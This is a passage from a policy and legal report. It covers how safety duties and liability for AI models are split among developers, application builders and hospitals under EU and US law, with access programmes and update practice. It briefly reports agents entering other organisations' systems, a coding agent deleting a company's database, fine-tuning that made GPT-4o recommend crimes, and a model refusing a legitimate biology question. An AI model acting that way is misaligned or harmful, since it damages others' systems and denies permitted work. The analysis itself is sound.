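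The actual disruption was probably much smaller, because the models were only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A deployer that still had its prompts and test results for an older model could go back to it quickly. One that had thrown them away would have had to close its product or run it untested. Deployers can't prevent a withdrawal like this, but they can keep a second model ready and run the same tests on it, preferably one from another developer in case an order covers all of the first developer's models.

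### Control through an interface and control of the weights

The June order was effective because Anthropic could switch off every copy of the two models that its customers used. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could have stopped further downloads from the company, but neither could have recovered the copies already downloaded. Most of the developer's other powers also depend on who runs the model. The table compares a model that the deployer rents without fine-tuning with one that the deployer runs itself.

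| Power | Developer's interface | Open weights on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Write the system prompt | Deployer, within the developer's hard rules | Deployer |
| Grant tools and permissions | Deployer | Deployer |
| Change the refusal training | Developer | Deployer |
| Add or tighten filters | Both, each on its own servers | Deployer |
| Monitor requests | Both, within the privacy terms | Deployer |
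| Retire a version | Developer | Deployer |
| Cut off access | Developer | Nobody, short of legal action |

When a deployer uses a model through the developer's interface, the deployer decides what the product is for and which data and systems the product can access. The developer controls the model's underlying behavior and whether the service continues. The developer's power to cut off a customer is strongest when the customer has no other supplier. Losing access could ruin a firm in that position, but a toymaker with several possible suppliers might be inconvenienced for only a week.

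A developer that releases open weights can still attach a licence and go to court if it learns of a breach, but it has no logs that would reveal one. Its choices may persist anyway, because changing a model takes skill as well as permission. A small firm that has never trained a model will probably leave the refusals unchanged, so the developer's decisions govern the product by default, although the developer has no way to enforce them. This does little to prevent misuse, because the people most likely to remove the safeguards are those who want to do harm.

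If a deployer rents open weights from a host, the host can read the traffic, change the version or close the account, much as a developer could. But the deployer can take the same weights to another host, and most of its tests should still be valid if the new host runs the model in the same way.

### Records that would show how developers use their powers

Outsiders know little about how often developers suspend customers, block requests or change a model in use. One criterion in Wan and colleagues' Index is whether a developer publishes statistics on enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic was the only developer to meet all five criteria on usage policies, including that one.

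A count of suspensions doesn't show how a developer learned of the problems behind them. Suppose two developers each suspend 100 customers in a year. One finds 90 of them through its own monitoring, while the other finds 10 and learns of the rest from journalists and campaigners. Both have the same formal powers, but the second relies mostly on outsiders to know when to use them. Records of suspensions should therefore include the source of each alarm, when the developer first had evidence, when it acted, and whether it later restored access. For FoloToy, such a record would show whether OpenAI had noticed the bear before 13 November and whether it restored the toymaker's access.

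Deployers would benefit from a similar record of every change to the model, the filters and any hidden instructions. It would include the notice customers received and the share of requests the developer blocked or sent to another model. A deployer whose error rate jumped on a particular day could then check whether anything had changed upstream. For open-weight models, hosts and deployers would have to keep these records themselves.

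None of this would reveal violations that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, an auditor could plant test customers that break the policy in known ways, much as PIRG did with its toy company. If the developer's monitoring caught 10 of 50 planted customers, its detection rate would be about 20%, so 90 real violators caught the same way would suggest about 450 in total. With only 50 planted customers, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 900, or higher still if real violators hide better than the planted ones.

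## What statutes and courts now assign to each party

Firms settle many of these matters by contract and habit, but lawmakers and courts can overrule them. Statutes written for AI mostly require precautions, such as testing a model or warning customers about its limits. Older rules on negligence and defective products determine who compensates a victim. As of December 2026, a firm can therefore owe damages even if it complies with every AI statute that applies to it, and breaking one does not necessarily make it liable to the victim.

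### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the application builder is the "provider" of an AI system, and the organisation that uses the system is the "deployer".

| Role in the Act | In the medical-notes product | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
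| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The developer | Keep technical documentation, inform application builders, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for models already on sale by then |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The same developer, if its model is among the most capable | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | As above |
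| Provider of a high-risk system | The software firm, if its product is high-risk | Manage risks, test accuracy, design for human oversight, show that the system meets the rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | The hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

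According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Developers of open-weight models below that level don't have to write the documentation if the licence is free and open.

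Article 53 is meant to give the software firm a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. But the annex listing the minimum contents covers the model's architecture, licence, input formats and training data, among other things, and leaves out test results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the results, but a small software firm may have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

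A voluntary code of practice spells out the duties for models with systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that developers who sign the code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These dangers have little to do with small errors such as a word dropped from a discharge letter. Developers must also test the model with tools attached, since customers will use it that way, and leave a safety margin for what the tests miss.

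### When a modifier becomes a provider

A firm that fine-tunes a model could in principle become the provider of a new one, with a developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to exceptional cases in which the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

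The medical software firm's training compute will fall far below the thresholds. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 5,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the notes takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even the lower fallback threshold is about 8,000 times higher.

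The Commission uses the amount of computation that goes into modifying a model to judge whether its generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, but computation is a poor measure of damage to safeguards. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o recommend crimes by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples, and a firm that did the same by accident would stay far below the threshold. The developer would keep its duties for the model it released, but nobody would have those duties for the altered version.

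Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital that used a general chat assistant to rank those patients by urgency would become a provider even if it did not train a model itself.

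The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably include such a statement.

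A supplier that disclaims high-risk uses may still have its own product classed as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the instructions or contracts make such uses look feasible and foreseeable.

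Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and a developer that supplies only the model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not of general-purpose models. A developer can hardly negotiate with every firm that downloads its weights, so the rule may be unworkable for open models unless a standard licence counts as an agreement. Authorities will be able to fine firms that break either of these duties to help.

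### Enforcement since August and the delay to high-risk duties

The model rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute recalls that the Commission sent requests for information about three weeks after it gained these powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them. The Commission is also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems.

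Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

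Products already on sale by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A software firm that sells a high-risk diagnostic scribe before August 2028 could therefore avoid the rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the model might count as such a change. If it does, the firm has a reason to keep using an old model, and it may lose its exemption when the developer retires that model.

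The plain medical-notes product probably isn't high-risk. The Act's health-related categories cover medical devices that need an outside assessment and uses such as triage or deciding who is eligible for care. The line probably falls where the MHRA draws it in the UK, between a scribe that only summarises and one that suggests diagnoses.

The amendments also divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises an application when the same company or group makes both the application and the model, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most others. If an AI scribe built on another firm's model starts dropping words, a national authority can investigate the firm that makes the scribe, but it must leave the model to the AI Office.

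A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 sets different tests for providers and deployers of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the rule, though the generator's provider may.

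Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. The first two fall to whoever trains the model. But the system's provider needs enough safeguards overall, so an application builder can't excuse itself by saying it didn't train the model.

### Defective software after 9 December 2026

The AI Act lets authorities fine firms but gives an injured patient no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it. Member states must write it into their own law, and details may differ between countries.

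The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

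A manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including faulty parts that it bought. The maker of a defective part is also liable if that part made the product defective. A foundation model inside a scribe looks very much like such a part, whether the software firm downloads it or reaches it over the internet. When both firms are liable, the victim can claim the full loss from either, and the firms settle their shares between themselves.

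The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Suppose the software firm's prompt limited summaries to 50 words, and the model dropped "null" to save space. The developer could argue that the prompt caused the error. The software firm could reply that any usable model should keep essential words.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, that was within its control. A developer that swaps models behind its own interface keeps that control, while one that has published weights can't update the copies others hold and so has a better chance of using the defence.

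The directive does not cover free and open-source software if nobody supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model would probably qualify for this exemption, but it is less clear whether a large company would. If the exemption applies and the model is defective, the software firm that built the model into its product bears the loss and cannot recover it from the model's developer.

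The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order a firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

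The AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed and won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient can't rely on a breach of those rules and has to point to some other broken rule, such as one in medical device law.

Firms also keep a defence that supporters of the strictest liability proposals would dislike. Unless a country opts out, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI firms will probably use this defence often, since even developers can't fully explain why a model drops a word. But the defence fails if someone could have found the defect, even without being able to explain it, and a clinician who knew to check 59 notes containing "null" would probably have found this one.

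### The withdrawn liability directive

Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, so a company such as PocketOS, whose database a coding agent deleted, could not use it to recover its losses. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a lost job or a refused loan. It also applies only to products that a firm has put on the market or into service, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent escapes during a developer's own tests.

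In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for negligence. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Victims not covered by the product liability rules now depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

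On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability act, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the new act to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, dismissed her opponents as out of touch.

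Kokalari is right that the EU already has extensive rules for AI, but fines under those rules go to the authorities. If an escaped agent damaged a company's systems, the company would still have to prove carelessness under national law to get compensation. The debate hasn't yet produced a new proposal.

### American statutes for developers and deployers

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and the Senate bills from September 2026 have not become law. States have passed several narrower statutes.

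| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents; the largest must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of similar models | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | Due to apply from January 2027 |
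| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about people | Documentation, notices and human review | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Both laws leave enforcement to the state, so an injured person can't sue under either. Neither law imposes duties on a hospital that deploys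 a model.

Colorado took the opposite approach in 2024 with a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but it never came into effect. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. A pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new start date of 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). A Trump administration executive order against state AI laws adds to the uncertainty (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

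The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The developer must tell the deployer the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limits and how people should review its output. The developer must also give notice of material updates "within a reasonable time", which might allow notice after the change. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against them, explain the tool's role.

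People can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overrule the tool and access to the underlying evidence, and must not "default to the system output". This standard is far more demanding than requiring somebody to review every decision. If it had applied to the physicians in the University of California, Davis pilot, leaving the 143 notes unedited wouldn't in itself have been a breach, but the hospital would have had to show that somebody had properly read them.

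In discrimination cases, Colorado law requires courts to divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither party can shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, but a developer that met its disclosure duties can still protect itself by contract against unintended uses.

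These rules may seldom apply to foundation model developers. The supplier of a component isn't a "developer" if another firm builds the component into a covered tool without the supplier's actual knowledge, so suppliers benefit from not asking what their customers are building. The law also exempts a chatbot that nobody markets for such decisions, as long as its usage policy forbids them. This exemption is much more generous than the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a disclaimer alone isn't enough.

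California's AB 316 bars a defendant that trained, fine-tuned or used an AI model from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty, and the defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another firm. If a hospital's agent deletes another company's records, for example, the hospital can argue that the developer was at fault, but not that the agent acted on its own.

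### Component makers and learned intermediaries

Most American victims will rely on state tort law, and two older doctrines will affect whether they can hold firms further up the supply chain liable. The component-parts doctrine protects a firm that sells a sound part that someone else builds into a dangerous product. The maker of a standard valve doesn't have to investigate every machine that contains one. The maker is liable if the valve itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the valve into the machine's design and that integration made the machine defective.

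Applied to AI, the doctrine gives developers a reason to limit the help they offer deployers. A developer that sends engineers to help the software firm adapt the model to clinical notes may prevent errors, but it also becomes easier to sue than if it only sold access and published a manual. EU law creates the opposite incentive for high-risk systems, because a supplier can face a fine for giving too little help.

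The other doctrine comes from medicine. The maker of a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor is a "learned intermediary" who can weigh the risks for that patient. A developer might similarly argue that it warned the software firm, or that the software firm warned the doctor, and that every doctor knows to check a draft.

Courts would have to stretch the doctrine to cover a scribe, because no doctor prescribes one. The doctrine also covers only the duty to warn, so it does not answer a claim that the model was badly designed. And it assumes that the intermediary can use the warning. A doctor cannot tell from a warning that "summaries may contain errors" which word is missing, but would know where to look if warned that the model sometimes drops negative findings from test results.

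### Early rulings and final ones

Courts have started to apply these ideas to AI, but the best-known American rulings came early in their cases. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy, so a plaintiff who wins at that stage has not yet proved them.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app he had exchanged messages with for months. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. She wasn't prepared at that stage to rule that the output was protected speech.

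The judge also let a claim against Google continue on the theory that it was a component maker, because the complaint alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. This is the closest an American court has come to deciding when a model supplier is liable for another firm's product. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Other plaintiffs can cite the order, but it doesn't bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app or the model was defective.

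*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company whose software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success, and alleges that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. On 12 July 2024, in an order that Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal judge let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

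The judge reasoned that a vendor can be liable alongside employers if they delegate the job of rejecting candidates to it, but that the maker of a spreadsheet that merely sorts applicants by the employer's own criteria wouldn't be. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the judge let the age claims go forward on behalf of a group of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated. Since Workday builds and supplies the application, the case can't settle what a foundation model's developer would be responsible for.

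A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. The ruling may not be final, since Schneier discusses what will happen "if the German ruling holds".

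Schneier estimates that Google's summaries produce 16,000 errors every second, by applying an error rate of about 10% to more than 5 trillion searches a year. His estimate is too high unless every search produces a summary. But even a tenth of that number would expose Google to many possible claims if the ruling survives.

The German court's reasoning counts against any firm that presents AI text as its own and relies on a disclaimer. It offers little guidance on how to split a loss between developer and deployer, because Google made both the model and the search page. The case also concerned members of the public, who are less able and less obliged to check a summary than a doctor signing a medical record.

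The clearest decision on a firm that used someone else's technology is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Unlike the *Garcia* and *Workday* orders, this decision was on the merits, after both sides had presented their evidence. But small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no reason to consider what the chatbot's supplier might owe.

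### Who pays for the missing "null"

The real patient whose scribe dropped "null" was in England, where neither EU nor US law applies. Suppose the same error happens in an EU country after the developer switches to a more concise model. The scribe was first sold in 2027. A doctor signs the letter without noticing the error, and the patient takes a multiple sclerosis drug they don't need, which damages their liver.

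The patient's strongest claim is against the software firm, because its scribe turned a negative medical test result into a diagnosis, and people are entitled to expect better of a medical product. The patient doesn't have to prove that the firm tested the scribe carelessly. They can ask for the firm's testing records, and a court might well regard the reversal of a medical result as an obvious malfunction.

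The patient can also claim against the developer by showing that the model itself was defective. If the loss is €300,000 and both firms are liable, the patient can collect all of it from the software firm. If a court then attributes 40% of the loss to the model, the software firm can recover €120,000 from the developer. The doctor's failure to notice doesn't reduce what the two firms owe the patient. The hospital neither made nor altered the scribe, so any liability it has would fall under national rules on medical negligence.

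In the United States, the patient would probably sue the hospital and the doctor first. A doctor who signs a letter without comparing it with the test result may have fallen below the professional standard of care, and a hospital is usually liable for the doctors it employs. A claim against the software firm is harder because the patient has to prove negligence or persuade a court to treat the scribe as a defective product, which courts in some states may refuse to do. To hold the developer liable, the patient also has to overcome the component-parts doctrine.

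| Party | Patient in the EU | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and doctor | Liable if careless, under national law | Liable if the doctor's check fell below the professional standard |
| Software firm | Liable for a defective scribe, careless or not | Liable if careless, or for a defect if the court treats software as a product |
| Developer | Liable with the software firm if the model was defective | Liable if careless, or if the model was defective or it helped integrate the model badly |

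The new American AI statutes would barely help an injured patient. Harm to one person is far below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Colorado's law excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review, and it largely exempts hospitals covered by federal health privacy law. In California, AB 316 would stop all the defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but each could still blame the others.

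Some states let the victim recover the whole loss from any liable defendant. Others, including Colorado, generally limit each defendant to its own share. Suppose a Colorado jury puts the loss at $300,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the developer. The patient gets $150,000 from the hospital and must win against the other two to recover the rest. If the patient sues only the hospital, it can ask the jury to assign fault to the absent firms, and the patient would go without the other $150,000.

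## Which safety decisions fit which party

A court divides a patient's loss among a hospital, a software firm and a developer after the patient has been harmed. Preventing the harm depends on the twelve decisions, from training data to incident response, and on which firm makes each one.

### Five tests

Five questions help to match decisions with firms.

1. Who has the knowledge that the decision needs, and what would it cost to pass on?
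2. Whose interests are closer to those of the people at risk? A hospital has a duty to its patients, but it has little reason to spend money protecting strangers from an attacker.
3. Would one action serve many deployers, as a repair to the model itself can?
4. Do choices about the model and the application have to match? If so, one firm should make both, or each needs warning of what the other will do.
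5. Who can still act after release, particularly if the weights are public?

Ability to act, knowledge and incentives can favour different firms. Ability comes first, because a firm can't usefully hold a decision it can't carry out. If several firms can act, the one that knows most about the risk should usually decide. But if that firm gains from a risk to other people, somebody else should limit its choices, since it may use its knowledge for its own benefit.

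| Decision | Who should make it | Main reason | What other firms should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Only the developer knows the data, and one correction reaches every customer | Report faults that may come from the data |
| Refusal training | Developer sets the default and outer limits; deployer adjusts within them | One safeguard serves everyone, but the deployer knows its users | Show who the users are and why they need a change |
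| Dangerous-capability tests | Developer | The danger hardly depends on the deployer | Repeat the tests after substantial fine-tuning |
| Release | Developer, within legal limits for the most capable models | Nobody can recall open weights, and outsiders bear much of the risk | Tell the developer what they would lose without the weights |
| Access terms | Developer, and the host for models it runs | Both can turn a customer away before any harm | Hold their own users to the terms |
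| Misuse monitoring | Whoever runs the model watches across customers; each deployer watches its own users | Each sees different evidence | Pass on warnings |
| Choice of use | Application builder, then using organisation | They know the task and the patients | Developer states where the model is unreliable |
| Tool permissions | Using organisation, starting from the builder's safe defaults | It knows its own systems and can withdraw access at once | Developer trains the model to stop and ask |
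| Domain testing | Application builder on the task, using organisation on its own patients | Records and local habits are costly to transfer | Developer supplies tests that others can rerun |
| Human review | Using organisation | It controls its staff's time | Builder makes omissions easy to spot |
| Acceptance of model updates | Deployer picks the date within a period that the developer sets | Prompts and filters have to suit the model | Developer gives notice and runs both versions for a while |
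| Incident response | Using organisation stops the product, application builder leads the investigation, developer repairs the model | Each can do something the others can't | Host preserves the records |

Training data, dangerous-capability tests, choice of use and domain testing are fairly easy to assign. Human review is harder, because a hospital that buys an AI scribe to save doctors' time has a reason to keep reviews short. The hospital should still make the decisions about review, since only it can give doctors more time, but the scribe's builder can help by displaying each patient's test result next to the sentence that summarises it.

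### Delegation within limits

For several decisions, the best arrangement is for the developer to set limits and the deployer to choose freely inside them. The textbook case of a software firm that wants a more permissive setting than the developer does can illustrate why. With a cap on how permissive the firm's choice can be, the developer's expected losses are:

| Firm's bias | Firm chooses freely | Firm chooses below the best cap | Developer decides on the firm's report |
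|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

The best cap is 1 minus the bias. At a bias of 0.3, the developer would rather decide alone than let the firm choose freely, but capping the firm's choice at 0.7 is better than either.

To choose the cap, the developer needs to know which way its customers tend to err and roughly how far, but not what suits a particular ward. However, the developer chooses the cap based on its own losses, so a developer that cares too little about patients will set it in the wrong place.

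### Refusals that specialists need loosened

Cybersecurity has the most developed system of adjustable limits, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for reduced blocking. The rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, create three tiers:

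| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

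No tier permits extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data, among other things. A larger customer decides which staff get access within its tier, and its administrator assigns the tier to a role or workspace. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access.

This arrangement makes good use of what each side knows. Anthropic understands what its models can do, but it can't easily tell whether a bank has agreed to an attack on its own network, so it asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A customer could lie, but it would also have to supply evidence such as a security certificate or an earlier test report.

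OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced security assessments. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the reduced refusals for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user also has to switch them on.

Both programmes are easier to join for an organisation that uses the model itself than for one that builds applications for others. OpenAI doesn't let customers extend Daybreak to their own customers, and refers those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service, and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model or see its raw output. An AI medical scribe would probably fail an equivalent rule, because doctors read the model's drafts.

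A medical version would therefore have to let builders pass the looser setting on to hospitals, but it could be worth the trouble. In the earlier overdose example, damage to medical products made up $30 million of the repair's $32 million cost. If the developer could vet each of the hundred medical firms for $10,000 and restore its product, the total would fall to $3 million, compared with $20 million for separate filters.

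Vetting gives developers a lot of power over who can do specialist work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos Preview model, and that the company then extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Small firms are less able to lobby, so developers should publish their criteria and give reasons when they refuse access.

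Limits that are too tight can also drive careful users to models that the developer doesn't control. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's attempt to ask several models about a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patients' samples so that scientists can study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist marked two of the open models' answers at 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. One question can't establish how often this happens, but in this case users could get the refused information from another model.

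Developers have started to offer specialist access in biology too. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, announces wider access to a life-sciences model for vetted developers and US government partners. That may help people who work on pandemic preparedness, but it does not give an ordinary hospital a setting that lets the model summarise an overdose case.

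### When to accept a new model

A model update can change what a customer is allowed to do as well as how the model behaves. Under Daybreak Blue, a security team gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. If the team upgrades without Red approval, some of its work may stop. Customers can't always keep using an older model, either. OpenAI will remove an older cyber model from its developer interface on 1 February 2027.

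The deployer has to judge whether its prompts, filters and staff are ready for a new model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends revalidating any agent when its underlying model changes. US banks may have no specific duty to do this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

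Deployers shouldn't be able to postpone updates forever, because old models cost money to run and may have weaker safeguards. The developer should set a period in which both versions work and let the deployer choose when to switch during it. Suppose the medical software firm has 20 hours of clinician time a week. Checking only the summaries that changed in an important way would take less than a week, but checking all 3,000 notes would take 12.5 weeks. A period of about four months would allow for the full check and some repairs.

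Switching on different dates also keeps a new fault from reaching every hospital's patients at once. If thirty hospitals switch first and each processes 1,000 notes in a week, they have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 notes. If someone recognises the fault and reports it, the other hospitals can wait for a repair before switching. But every hospital would prefer to switch later, so the developer may have to offer a discount to those that go first.

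If attackers have found a way around a safeguard, the developer should block the attack immediately, even if the fix disrupts some products. That same day, it should tell deployers what it changed so they know what to test.

### Watching for misuse

Suppose someone steals a doctor's login and uses the medical-notes product to write attack code. The hospital can find out that the doctor is on holiday. The software firm can see that the account has stopped sending clinical notes. Only the developer or a cloud host can notice that forty accounts at different firms are asking for the same code.

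Each party should therefore monitor what it can see. The hospital should check who is using its accounts, the software firm should look for strange uses of its product, and the firm that runs the model should look for patterns across customers. The firm that runs the model should also have the final say on suspending a user, because a deployer has less reason to protect the attacker's victims and may not want to lose a paying user.

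Privacy is the main obstacle. A hospital may refuse to let a developer keep patients' records for 30 days. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers in its cyber programme keep the data in cloud storage they control. This is also delegation within limits, since the developer requires the records to be kept and the customer decides where. It will work well against misuse only if the developer can still compare activity across customers quickly.

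When a model's weights are open, the host takes over much of the developer's role. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, distinguish between hosts that run a model for customers, which can monitor its use directly, and hosts that only offer it for download, which have to rely on reports of abuse. A deployer that runs its own copy can monitor how its staff use the model, but no other party monitors the deployer.

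### What an agent may touch

Tool permissions belong mainly with the deploying firm, because it knows what its systems contain and can withdraw access itself. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* suggests ranking agents by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions and the damage they could do. Permissions, review and rate limits should be part of the design before deployment.

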